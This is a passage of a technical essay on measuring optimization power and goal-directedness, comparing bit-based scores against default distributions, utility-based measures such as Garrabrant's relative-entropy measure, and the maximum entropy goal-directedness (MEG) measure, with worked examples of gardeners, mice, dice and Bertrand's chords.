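5. But it isn't clear what "the same apart from the system" means. The system may have affected everything around it, and the worst outcome with the system in it is an impossible world, because the system would have prevented it.

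Armstrong suggested describing worlds coarsely, so that two worlds count as the same if they agree on some limited list of features. Naiff and Goel describe a later version in which the list has billions of entries, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange.

The list is then difficult to choose, because it has to reflect what people care about. Including only large objects, such as planets and mountains, and leaving out atoms would not achieve this. Suppose an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the orbits of the planets deviate noticeably within a billion years. Judged by the mass displaced, this matters far more than the death of every human being. Lindner and colleagues add that coarse features do not get rid of chaos, since tiny actions can change the weather, which is itself a coarse feature.

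We can compute a score in bits without a full matching. For each default world, we only have to decide whether it is at least as good as the real one. The preference ordering is enough for this if it ranks worlds with and without the optimizer on the same scale. For example, if the gardener ranks worlds by the number of weeds in the garden, we can count the weeds whether or not the gardener exists. Step 4 therefore requires more than the score does for such orderings.

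The problem remains when the ordering concerns the optimizer itself. Suppose a tortoise wants above all to be alive in spring. If the default is a world without the tortoise, the default probability of doing as well as survival is zero, so surviving scores infinitely many bits even if the tortoise sleeps all winter. The null action, sleeping, is a better default here. If nine in ten sleeping tortoises survive the winter, surviving scores 0.15 bits.

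### Herrmann's puzzle about known optimizers

The observer's beliefs raise a different problem. In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and three co-authors tried to connect the theory of rational choice with a picture of an optimizer as a system that moves towards a small set of target states from many starting points. To say that the target is small, they needed a measure of size. Probability seemed the natural one, but in their view a probability always expresses somebody's beliefs. This produced a puzzle:

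1. A system counts as an optimizer only if its target is improbable.
2. "Improbable" means improbable according to someone's beliefs.
3. Anyone who knows that a capable optimizer is at work expects it to reach its target.
4. So for anyone who knows about the optimizer, the target is not improbable and the system does not count as an optimizer.

If optimization is measured against an observer's beliefs, competent work scores almost nothing when the observer is well informed. Suppose a garden stays free of weeds with a probability of 0.99 if it has a gardener and 0.01 if it doesn't, and a neighbour is 90% sure that it has one. The neighbour gives a weed-free garden a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so a weed-free garden scores −log₂ 0.892 ≈ 0.17 bits. Once the neighbour has met the gardener, the probability rises to 0.99 and the score falls to 0.014 bits.

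A commenter replied that the target's probability should be small without the agent, or if the agent's actions followed a maximum-entropy distribution, and large when the agent is present. This removes the contradiction, because "improbable" in step 1 and "expects" in step 3 then refer to different distributions. The weed-free garden has a probability of 0.01 without the gardener and 0.99 with the gardener, and the difference is the gardener's contribution.

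Herrmann granted that this works if the observer is unsure whether the agent is present, because the observer can then condition on the agent's absence. The neighbour who is 90% sure there is a gardener can still assign a probability to the garden being weed-free without one, which gives 6.6 bits. But Herrmann thought it harder to specify the distribution in a principled way when we know that the agent is there. Someone who is certain there is a gardener gives "no gardener" a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. That person has to use knowledge of how weeds grow to work out what would happen to the soil without a gardener.

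Conditioning can give the wrong answer even when it is possible. Suppose half of the yards without gardeners are paved, and so have no weeds, while an unpaved yard without a gardener has a 0.01 chance of being free of weeds. The probability that a yard without a gardener is free of weeds is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and against this default the gardener's work scores about 1 bit. But the garden would not become paved if the gardener left, so 0.01 is the better default, which gives a score of 6.6 bits. The default should describe what would happen if we removed the optimizer and left everything else in place, which may differ from what usually happens in places without an optimizer.

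### Demski's forgetting problem

Removing the optimizer while leaving everything else in place may be harder than it sounds. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher and one of Herrmann's co-authors, discusses the problem using an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns.

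If there are ten intersections with three choices at each and only one route works, a driver who turned at random would arrive with probability 1/3¹⁰, or one in 59,049, so your friend scores 15.8 bits. But Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, observes that we can't get this default by sampling from your beliefs. You believe that your friend knows the way, so you would predict that they will make random-looking turns and arrive on time whichever turns they take.

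To construct the default, you have to forget your friend's skill and remember everything else, including the streets, the traffic and the fact that the car works. Demski accepts that it is often clear how to do this, but he suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector", since you must know which part of your model is the agent before you can delete it. We could then use the score to check an agent we had already found, but not to find one.

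Even when we know which agent is optimizing, it may be unclear how much of it to delete. If we delete your friend altogether, nobody is driving and the car stays parked. If we delete only your friend's knowledge of the city, your friend might ask for directions and arrive on time half the time, which would make the score 1 bit.

One commenter on Demski's essay did not find the deletion strange. He judges a friend's competence by comparing what the friend does with what he imagines a typical person would do in the same situation. He also described climbing a hill where he expected a forest and finding a grid of suburban houses. Here nobody has to forget anything, because he formed the expectation before the discovery. Demski replied that people can do this, but he doubted there was a satisfying mathematical version that didn't already rely on detecting agents.

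It might help to average over many cases, so that no single optimizer has much influence on the default. *The optimization toolbox*, a draft that Altair published in 2023, calculates how many bits a system gains from its actual starting state over some period and subtracts the average gain from a set of other starting states. Suppose a river carries empty boats downstream, and each gains 3 bits on a ranking that favours places further downstream. If a boat with a rower gains 5 bits, comparing it with empty boats credits the rower with 2. But if every boat in the comparison has a rower, the average is also 5 and the credit is zero. Whoever chooses the comparison set must therefore still make sure that most of its boats are empty.

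Altair's draft also describes something closer to a way to detect optimizers. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called glider guns, repeatedly send out small moving patterns called gliders. If we rank boards by the number of gliders, we can flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 generations and see whether the number drops. The cells that ruin the result when flipped are a reasonable answer to where the optimizer is.

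The test needs a ranking and a system that we can rerun, but not a default distribution, so we can apply it before choosing one. It can go wrong when flipping a blank cell creates a new pattern that later crashes into the gun. Altair compares this to an asteroid, and an empty stretch of space isn't part of the optimizer just because an asteroid could have come from there. The test also can't locate optimizers that are spread out. Natural selection, for example, has no particular place that we could remove, because life would grow back over any square mile of the Earth that we cleared.

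Demski replaces the artificial default with the observer's actual beliefs. By his definition, you regard Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, after learning what Bob chose, you would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. For example, suppose you don't know the way to the airport. When your friend turns left, you conclude that left is the right way, so you can regard your friend as an agent without imagining a case where they are lost.

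This gives a yes or a no instead of a number of bits. Demski suggested ranking agents by asking whose choice you would still follow after hearing the other's, but a commenter found a counterexample. Suppose you want to guess a hidden coin. Yvonne guesses right three times out of four, Zoe guesses right 99 times out of 100, and Xavier knows nothing about the coin but raises a hand whenever Zoe is wrong. You would follow Yvonne over Xavier, because his hand tells you nothing about the coin unless you know Zoe's guess. You would also follow Zoe over Yvonne. But you would not always follow Zoe over Xavier, because when he raises a hand, you should guess the opposite of what Zoe says. The ranking is therefore not transitive, so it cannot replace a scale of bits.

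The commenter who defended deletion also objected that children are agents even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski answered that children still surprise him in pursuit of their goals, and that one can judge from the perspective of an observer with less knowledge or computing power. The second answer requires choosing a perspective, which using the observer's own beliefs was meant to avoid.

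### The tail-probability objection

A good default distribution doesn't make a score evidence of an optimizer. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The default probability of the target set is a p-value, and the score is its negative base-2 logarithm, so the usual 0.05 threshold corresponds to 4.3 bits. The commenter who imagined optimizers that always achieve at least 100 bits was making a familiar objection to p-values, that they count better outcomes which never happened and ignore the alternative hypothesis.

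The remedy is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the actual result with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. Multiplying the prior odds that there is an optimizer by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

Suppose outcomes are so finely divided that the probability of scoring at least s bits by chance is 2⁻ˢ. A score between 10 and 11 bits then has a default probability of 2⁻¹⁰ − 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048. In the commenter's case an optimizer never scores this low, so the ratio of its probability to the default probability is zero. If an optimizer would score this low one time in a million, the ratio is about 0.002, which is evidence of nearly 500 to 1 against an optimizer.

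The commenter added that the original reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If the range is 0 to 100 bits, each one-bit interval has a probability of 1/100 when there is an optimizer.

| Result | Default probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.08 |
| 5 to 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.64 |
| 6 to 7 bits | 1/128 | 1.28 |
| 10 to 11 bits | 1/2,048 | 20 |
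| 20 to 21 bits | 1/2,097,152 | 20,972 |

Each additional bit doubles the ratio, so a higher score is stronger evidence for an optimizer, as Yudkowsky held. But scores below 6 bits are evidence against an optimizer, and a score of 10 bits favours one by a factor of about 20, not the factor of a thousand that a reader might infer from the p-value.

These ratios assume that we know what the optimizer wants. If we don't, then according to *Measuring Optimization Power* we have to use some of the evidence to identify its goal. Suppose the prior odds of an optimizer are 1 to 1,000, and it could have any of 1,000 equally likely goals. The result scores between 30 and 31 bits on one of these goals, and an optimizer with that goal would have a 1/100 chance of scoring in this range. The probability of the result with an optimizer is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, and the default probability is 2⁻³¹,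 so the ratio is about 21,500 and the final odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of an optimizer. If the result had scored between 20 and 21 bits, the odds would be about 48 to 1 against.

For continuous outcomes, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of two densities, so, like relative entropy, it does not depend on the parametrization. But it does depend on the default distribution, as the score does. If one untended garden in ten stays free of weeds, instead of one in a hundred, the score of a weed-free garden falls from 6.6 bits to 3.3, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a gardener falls from 99 to 9.9.

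## How much a score changes when the reference distribution changes

A garden without weeds scores 6.6 bits under one forecast for untended gardens and 3.3 bits under another. Under both forecasts, it scores at least as many bits as a garden with three weeds. Some comparisons between scores hold under every reference distribution, and others reverse when the distribution changes.

### Comparisons that always hold

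Changing the reference distribution never makes a worse outcome score higher than a better one. If outcome y ranks at least as high as outcome x, every outcome at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, so the target set of y lies inside the target set of x. The target set of y is therefore at most as probable as that of x under any reference distribution, and y scores at least as many bits. For example, a cut one millimetre from the centre of the cake scores higher than a cut one centimetre away under all three of Bertrand's constructions.

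Two outcomes can have the same score if the reference distribution gives no probability to the outcomes between them. If untended gardens have either no weeds or more than fifty, a garden with three weeds scores the same as a garden with ten.

The guarantee does not extend to gambles. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, compares two agents. A bold agent brings about the best of four outcomes half of the time and the third best otherwise. A cautious agent brings about the second best 99 times in 100 and the fourth best otherwise. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which agent does better, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. One remedy is to score each outcome in bits against a reference distribution and average the scores.

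Which agent scores higher depends on the reference distribution. With equal weights, the four outcomes score 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits from best to worst, so the bold agent averages 1.21 bits and the cautious agent 0.99. If the reference distribution gives probability 1/2 to the best outcome and 1/2 to the third best, the top two outcomes score 1 bit each and the other two score 0. The bold agent then averages 0.5 bits, and the cautious agent still averages 0.99.

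The same method works for any number of outcomes. We choose a rank and give probability 1/2 to the best outcome and 1/2 to the outcome just below that rank. Every result at the chosen rank or higher then scores 1 bit and every other result scores 0, so an agent's average score is its probability of reaching the rank. If each of two agents is more likely than the other to reach some rank, we can put either one ahead by choosing the rank. Their order is safe from reversal only if one agent is at least as likely as the other to reach every rank.

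### How far two scores can differ

Let p and q be two reference distributions. Suppose that everywhere in the target set T, the density of p is at least a times and at most b times the density of q. Adding up over T preserves these limits:

a × q(T) ≤ p(T) ≤ b × q(T)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm reverses the inequalities:

(bits under q) − log₂ b ≤ (bits under p) ≤ (bits under q) − log₂ a

The two scores therefore differ by at most a constant, however small the target is.

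For example, equal weights on frequency give violet light, at 400 nanometres, 1.75 times the density that equal weights on wavelength give it. The factor falls to 1/1.75 for red light at 700 nanometres and lies in between for all other visible colours. The two scores therefore can't differ by more than log₂ 1.75, or 0.81 bits, whatever colours a painter prefers. The painter who wanted blue scored 1.58 and 1.09 bits, a difference of 0.49, and the one who wanted red scored 1.58 and 2.19, a difference of 0.61.

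No smaller limit would hold for every goal. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), the largest value of p(A)/q(A) over all sets A equals the largest ratio of the densities, and *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) gives the corresponding result for differences in either direction. For a painter who wants exactly 400 nanometres and gets very close, the score changes by nearly the full 0.81 bits. The maximum of the log-ratio of the densities belongs to the same family of measures as relative entropy, which is the average of the log-ratio, as van Erven and Harremoës explain in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012).

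The limit on how much the score can change grows when we add up scores for independent systems, because the ratios multiply. Switching the reference from a fair die to the die that averages 4.5 changes the score of a single six by 1.06 bits and the score of a hundred sixes in a row by 106 bits.

If the density of p divided by the density of q tends to zero as outcomes approach the best one, the gap between the two scores grows without bound as the target T shrinks toward that outcome. For any ε > 0, once T is small enough, the density of p is less than ε times the density of q throughout T, so p(T) is less than ε × q(T). The score under p is then higher than the score under q by more than log₂(1/ε) bits.

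Both cases occur among Bertrand's chords. The probability formulas for the three constructions give these densities for the distance d between a chord and the centre of a circle with radius 1:

- equal weights on distance along a radius: 1
- equal weights on endpoints: (2/π)/√(1 − d²)
- equal weights on midpoints: 2d

The ratio of the endpoint density to the radius density rises from 2/π, or 0.64, at the centre to 0.74 at d = 1/2. A cut at distance 1/2 must therefore score between 0.44 and 0.65 bits more under the endpoint construction than under the radius construction, and the actual difference is 0.58 bits. The ratio of the midpoint density to the radius density is 2d, which tends to zero at the centre. For a cut at distance d, the two scores differ by log₂(1/d) bits, which grows without bound as d approaches zero.

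Now suppose that a second baker wants the thinnest possible slice, and so prefers cuts close to the edge of the cake.

| Equal weights on | Bits for a cut within 2⁻¹⁰ of the centre | Bits for a cut within 2⁻¹⁰ of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| endpoints | 10.65 | 5.15 |
| distance along a radius | 10 | 10 |
| midpoints | 20 | 9 |

At the edge, the midpoint density is only twice the radius density, so these two scores never differ by more than 1 bit for the baker who wants thin slices. The endpoint density has no upper limit there, because the √(1 − d²) in its denominator tends to zero, and the endpoint score falls further below the other two as the slices get thinner. Swapping the radius construction for the endpoint construction therefore changes the score a lot for a baker who wants thin slices, but hardly at all for one who wants to halve the cake.

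### Comparing optimizers with different goals

Nested target sets guarantee that a comparison keeps its order when the reference distribution changes only if both scores use the same ranking. Suppose two machinists work in the factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. One wants small cubes and makes a cube with an edge of 0.5 cm, and the other wants large cubes and makes a cube with an edge of 1.6 cm.

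With equal weights on edge length, the machinist who wants small cubes hits a target of probability 0.5/2 = 1/4 and scores 2 bits. The machinist who wants large cubes hits a target of probability 0.4/2 = 1/5 and gets a slightly better score of 2.32 bits.

With equal weights on volume, the small cube's target has probability 0.125/8 = 1/64, which is 6 bits. The large cube has a volume of 4.096 cm³, so its target has probability 3.904/8 = 0.488, which is 1.04 bits. The machinist who wants small cubes now leads by almost 5 bits.

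Such reversals are possible whenever neither target set contains the other. If we put almost all of the probability on outcomes in one set but not the other, the optimizer that hit the first set scores close to zero, and we can make the other optimizer's score as high as we like.

If the ratio of the two densities lies between a and b for all outcomes, switching distributions changes the difference between two scores by at most log₂(b/a) bits. For the two ways of weighting visible light, this limit is 1.61 bits, so a painter who scores higher than another by more than that under one weighting also scores higher under the other, whatever the two painters' goals. For edge length and volume there is no such limit, because the ratio of the densities tends to zero as the cubes get smaller.

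People disagree about whether comparisons across goals make sense. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, one commenter imagined two agents, identical except that one had an easy task and the other an almost impossible one. He was unsure whether a measure should rate them equally or rate the successful one higher, and he concluded that we should compare only agents with the same goal. Someone replied that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimization power, even if the comparison is unfair.

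Scores in bits don't fit either answer well. If the easy task would probably have been done anyway, the successful agent scores little more than the one that failed, so a comparison across goals is only as reliable as the forecast of what would have happened by default.

### Measures that use utilities

A score in bits doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. In *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair imagined two optimizers that achieved equally good results and had the same probability of doing better by chance, but one missed outcomes far better than any the other missed. Both get the same score, although the one that missed the far better outcomes seems less impressive.

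Utilities are numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. These changes shouldn't affect a sensible measure of optimization either.

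Averaging bits can wrongly rank a gamble above one with higher expected utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the reference distribution. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the worst outcome half the time and the best otherwise has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

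Yudkowsky suggested another approach in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If we know the utilities, we can ask how unlikely it is that a plan drawn from all possible plans would have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The argument from nested target sets then applies to plans, so a plan with a higher expected utility never scores lower. But we need a reference distribution over plans.

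*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a score in bits that takes utilities into account. We measure each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score if it is almost as good as the best. But the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best two always contribute all of it, and the second best always scores zero.

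The authors also rejected this measure because it depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. Adding an impossible disaster moves the score towards ordinary bits, because all the possible outcomes are then almost equally far above the worst one and contribute in proportion to their probabilities. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, and adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises this to 1.58. The authors thought such a disaster could make the score arbitrarily low, but the dependence on an impossible outcome is a defect in either direction.

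The same post discusses an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who gives each outcome a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. The post uses 2 instead of e so the results are in bits. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome with a code suited to those probabilities. But each unit of utility counts as one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing the agent's preferences.

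### Six requirements and what satisfies them

In August 2023, a sequel to that post turned these complaints into formal requirements. Let p be the default distribution, r the distribution of results the optimizer produces, and u the utility function.

1. Small changes in p, r or u make only small changes in the measure.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to u makes no difference.
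4. The measure is zero if r has the same expected utility as p.
5. If one distribution of results has a higher expected utility than another, its score is higher.
6. The score of a gamble between two distributions of results is the weighted average of their scores.

The sequel also includes an informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. Under requirement 6, each outcome has its own score, and a gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. This requirement comes from the analogy with entropy, which is also an average over outcomes.

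Average bits meet requirements 2, 3 and 6 and fail the others. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits. If the middle outcome's utility rises to 4, the best outcome keeps its score of 1.58 until the two tie, and then its score drops to 0.58, which violates requirement 1.

The sequel's Proposition 1 identifies the measures that meet all six requirements. They all have the form

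k × (expected utility under r − expected utility under p)

Here k is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on r.

The proof starts from requirement 6, which makes the measure the average of some number v(x) attached to each outcome x. By requirement 5, ranking gambles by their average v gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions whose averages rank all gambles alike differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so v(x) = k × u(x) + c. Requirement 4 makes the average of v under p zero, so c must be −k times the default expected utility.

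Requirements 2 and 3 constrain k. If we double all the utilities, k must halve. We could, for example, set k to 1 divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The result doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Requirements 1 and 4 together imply that the score approaches zero smoothly as every utility shrinks towards zero, but by requirement 2 this shrinking doesn't change the score.

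The default distribution therefore fixes the zero point, and it may affect the scale through k. Changing it can't reverse the order of two optimizers with the same utility function, even when their results are gambles, because they are ranked by expected utility. But it can change the ratio of their scores. Suppose two optimizers achieve expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If the default distribution's expected utility is 0.5, the better optimizer's score is a third higher, and if it is 0.7, the score is twice as high.

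The authors took the proposition as evidence that any measure meeting all six requirements is little more than expected utility, and they considered which requirement to drop. A commenter questioned requirements 4 and 5. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter saw no reason to count the robbery as less optimization. The disagreement is about whether optimization means achieving something difficult or something desirable. People who mean difficulty would reject the proposition's premises, so it gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

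### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed dropping requirement 6. He starts with disturbance, meaning how far an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. With relative entropy as the measure of disturbance, this is

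the least D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of r

An action that changes a lot but improves little therefore gets a low score. If expected utility falls, the measure is negative. Its size is then the smallest D(r‖p′) over all p′ at least as good as the default, which is the size of the smallest change that would undo the loss.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, success and failure, and the optimizer succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of a default probability of 0.5. The nearest distribution that does as well is the one with a success probability of exactly 0.8, so the measure is

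0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) = −0.34 + 0.66 = 0.32 bits

The measure fails requirement 6. With the same default, an agent that succeeds with probability 0.7 scores 0.13 bits and one that succeeds with probability 0.9 scores 0.74, for an average of 0.43. Choosing between the two agents by a coin flip gives a success probability of 0.8, which scores only 0.32.

With more outcomes, we can still calculate the measure by searching for one number, λ. If U is the achieved expected utility and M the highest possible utility, the measure is the maximum over λ, from 0 to 1/(M − U), of the default average of log₂(1 − λ(u − U)). Perrault (2025) states this formula in *Sharper Perturbed-Kullback-Leibler Exponential Tail Bounds for Beta and Dirichlet Distributions*. Statisticians already use the same quantity in the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several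 slot machines by trying them. There it measures how strongly each play of a machine is expected to count against the hypothesis that the machine pays at least a certain amount on average.

We can apply the formula to eight equally likely outcomes with utilities 0 to 7. An optimizer that always brings about the second-best outcome has an expected utility of 6. The maximum is at λ ≈ 0.81, which gives a score of 1.07 bits, compared with 2 ordinary bits. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion instead of 7, the optimizer still scores 2 ordinary bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives about −0.19, because the optimizer has eliminated the one-in-eight default chance of getting ten trillion.

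Requirement 5 holds as long as the measure is finite. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) cites a result on how fast the measure rises with the required average. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the slope is positive whenever that average exceeds the default, so a higher expected utility gives a higher score.

The measure is infinite for an optimizer that is certain to achieve the best outcome, unless that outcome was already certain by default. Such an optimizer's p′ gives failure a probability of zero, so the term for failure in D(p‖p′) divides by zero. Someone who turns a coin to heads by hand and never fails scores infinitely many bits, whereas the ordinary score is 1 bit. If they succeed 99% of the time, they score 2.33 bits. This makes sense if we think of D(p‖p′) as the average evidence against p′ from a result produced by p,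 since a single default failure refutes the claim that failure never happens.

Exchanging the two arguments removes the infinity. D(p′‖p) is the average evidence that the optimizer's results provide against the default. In an example from van Erven and Harremoës, conditioning the default distribution on landing in the target set T gives a distribution whose relative entropy with respect to the default is exactly −log p(T). This is the ordinary number of bits of optimization, which is therefore also the smallest D(p′‖p) among all distributions p′ that are certain to hit the target.

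Perrault notes that the exchanged version, D(p′‖p), appears in bounds on the probability that an average over many trials strays far from its expected value. For a fair die and a required average of 4.5, the smallest D(p′‖p) is 0.257 bits per roll, or 25.7 bits for 100 rolls. The bound guarantees that the score for 100 rolls averaging at least 4.5 is at least 25.7 bits, and the exact score was about 29 bits. The exchanged version is therefore better for anyone who wants a measure for gambles that agrees with how improbable the results are.

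### The measures side by side

The table compares the measures for two outcomes, success with a utility of 1 and failure with a utility of 0. The optimizer's probability of success stays at 0.8, and only the default probability changes. Two rows use measures that commenters suggested. One divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of the default utility, and the other divides it by the largest possible gain. Altair's 2012 proposal concerned rates of change over time, so the table adapts it to two distributions by dividing the gain by the size of the default expected utility.

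| Measure | Default 0.8 | Default 0.5 | Default 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bits | 0.26 | 0.80 | 2.66 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| Garrabrant's measure, arguments exchanged | 0 | 0.28 | 1.97 |
| Gain in expected utility | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0 | 0.60 | 2.33 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gain divided by default utility | 0 | 0.60 | 7.00 |

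Average bits are above zero even when the optimizer makes no difference, because a random draw from the default distribution also scores above zero on average. All the other measures are zero in that case.

When the default falls from 0.5 to 0.1, average bits rise by a factor of 3.3, Garrabrant's measure by 5.1 and the gain in utility by 2.3, while the share of the possible gain rises by only 30%. The gain divided by default utility rises almost twelvefold, but it violates requirement 3, because adding 10 to both utilities changes it from 7.00 to 0.07. Altair argued that utility has a natural zero, the point where an optimizer has no resources and so can't do anything. A commenter preferred to use the gain itself.

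The measures differ even more when success is very rare by default. At a default probability of one in a thousand, average bits reach 7.97 and keep growing as the probability falls further. Garrabrant's measure reaches 2.31 and can't exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the optimizer still fails one time in five. Garrabrant's measure therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly the optimizer has eliminated failure, and is of little use for measuring how improbable a success was.

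Changing the reference distribution can still reverse which of two goals scores higher when the scores use utilities. Suppose the machinist who wants large cubes has a utility equal to the edge length in centimetres, and the machinist who wants small ones has a utility of minus that length. With equal weights on edge length, the default average edge length is 1 cm and the standard deviation is 0.58 cm. The 1.6 cm cube is then a gain of 1.04 standard deviations for the first machinist, and the 0.5 cm cube is a gain of 0.87 for the second. With equal weights on volume, the default average edge length is 1.5 cm and the standard deviation is 0.39 cm, so the first machinist's gain falls to 0.26 and the second's rises to 2.58.

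## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: measuring a policy against random action

The measures so far compare an optimizer's results with what chance would produce. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, instead compares the optimizer's actions with random actions. An agent gets a high MEG score if assuming it pursues a certain goal predicts its actions much better than uniform guessing does.

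### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about its code. MEG measures how much ascribing a goal helps with prediction.

The standard example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Its policy gives the probability of each move for each position of the cheese.

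To work out the effects of a policy, we need a model of what causes what. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, plus a table of each variable's probabilities given its direct causes. In the example, the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Multiplying the matching entries in the three tables gives the probability of any combination of values. We can also use the network to predict the effects of interventions. If someone picks the mouse up and puts it at the left end, we replace the table for the mouse's move and keep the other two.

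A causal influence diagram marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and leaves the decisions' probability tables blank. A policy fills in those tables, so we can calculate the expected utility of any policy. MacDermott and colleagues treat the utility as the observer's hypothesis. They start with the ordinary network, guess that the mouse's move is a decision about cheese, and add a utility variable that depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

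### The definition step by step

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and we guess that its utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without. Its expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

1. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. Here these are all the numbers from −1 to 1.
2. For each of them, find the policy with the highest entropy that attains it. These policies are the models of a goal-directed mouse, one for each level of competence.
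3. Score each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves.
4. Take the best of these scores and subtract the score of a model that gives every action the same probability.

In symbols, with π for the agent's policy and π* for a model from step 2,

MEG(π) = the maximum over π* of the average under π of Σ [log π*(action) − log (1/number of actions)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and every probability is conditional on what the agent observes before it decides.

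In step 2, the mouse could also average 80% by always finding the cheese when it is on the left and finding it only 60% of the time when it is on the right. That policy has an entropy of 0.49 bits, whereas going towards the cheese 80% of the time on either side has 0.72 bits. The policy with the highest entropy therefore spreads its mistakes evenly when nothing in the goal distinguishes the two sides.

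Maximizing entropy with a fixed average gives an exponential distribution, as with the die that averages 4.5. Here the fixed average is the expected utility, and the result is a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). β measures competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches perfect play. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)). This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69.

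| Model's probability of going towards the cheese | β | Score against the 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | −0.34 |
| 1 | ∞ | −∞ |

The best model is as competent as the mouse, and the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A model of perfect play fails completely for the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, because it gives the mouse's mistakes a probability of zero. Step 2 therefore includes models of every level of competence, since otherwise only a perfect agent could count as having a goal.

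### Two uses of maximum entropy

The definition uses maximum entropy twice: to choose the family of models in step 2 and the uniform policy in step 4, which has the highest entropy of all policies. The uniform policy is also the model in that family with β = 0.

The two uses rest on different assumptions. In using the family, we assume that an agent with a given goal and competence does nothing else on purpose. In setting the zero, we assume that an agent without the goal would choose all actions equally often. We could keep the family and change the zero. If a mouse with no interest in cheese would still go towards it 60% of the time, then by the figures in the table the 80% mouse would score only 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13 bits above this new zero.

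We could also keep random action as the zero point and change the family of models we compare with it. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, who had objected to Yudkowsky's score in 2008, published a related measure in 2018. They model a goal-directed agent as ε-greedy, meaning that it picks at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. Suppose an animal can go to three places worth 10, 9 and 0 to it, and visits them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time. The best soft-optimal model predicts 54%, 42% and 4%, and scores 0.38 bits. The best ε-greedy model predicts 60%, 20% and 20%, and scores 0.21 bits because it gives the second-best place the same probability as the worst.

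### What the score depends on

The exponential form makes MEG easier to interpret. As with the die, the average log-probability depends on the agent's policy only through the average that we hold fixed, which here is the expected utility. At the best β, the model has the same expected utility as the agent, so for a known utility function,

MEG = entropy of the uniform policy − highest entropy of any policy with the agent's expected utility

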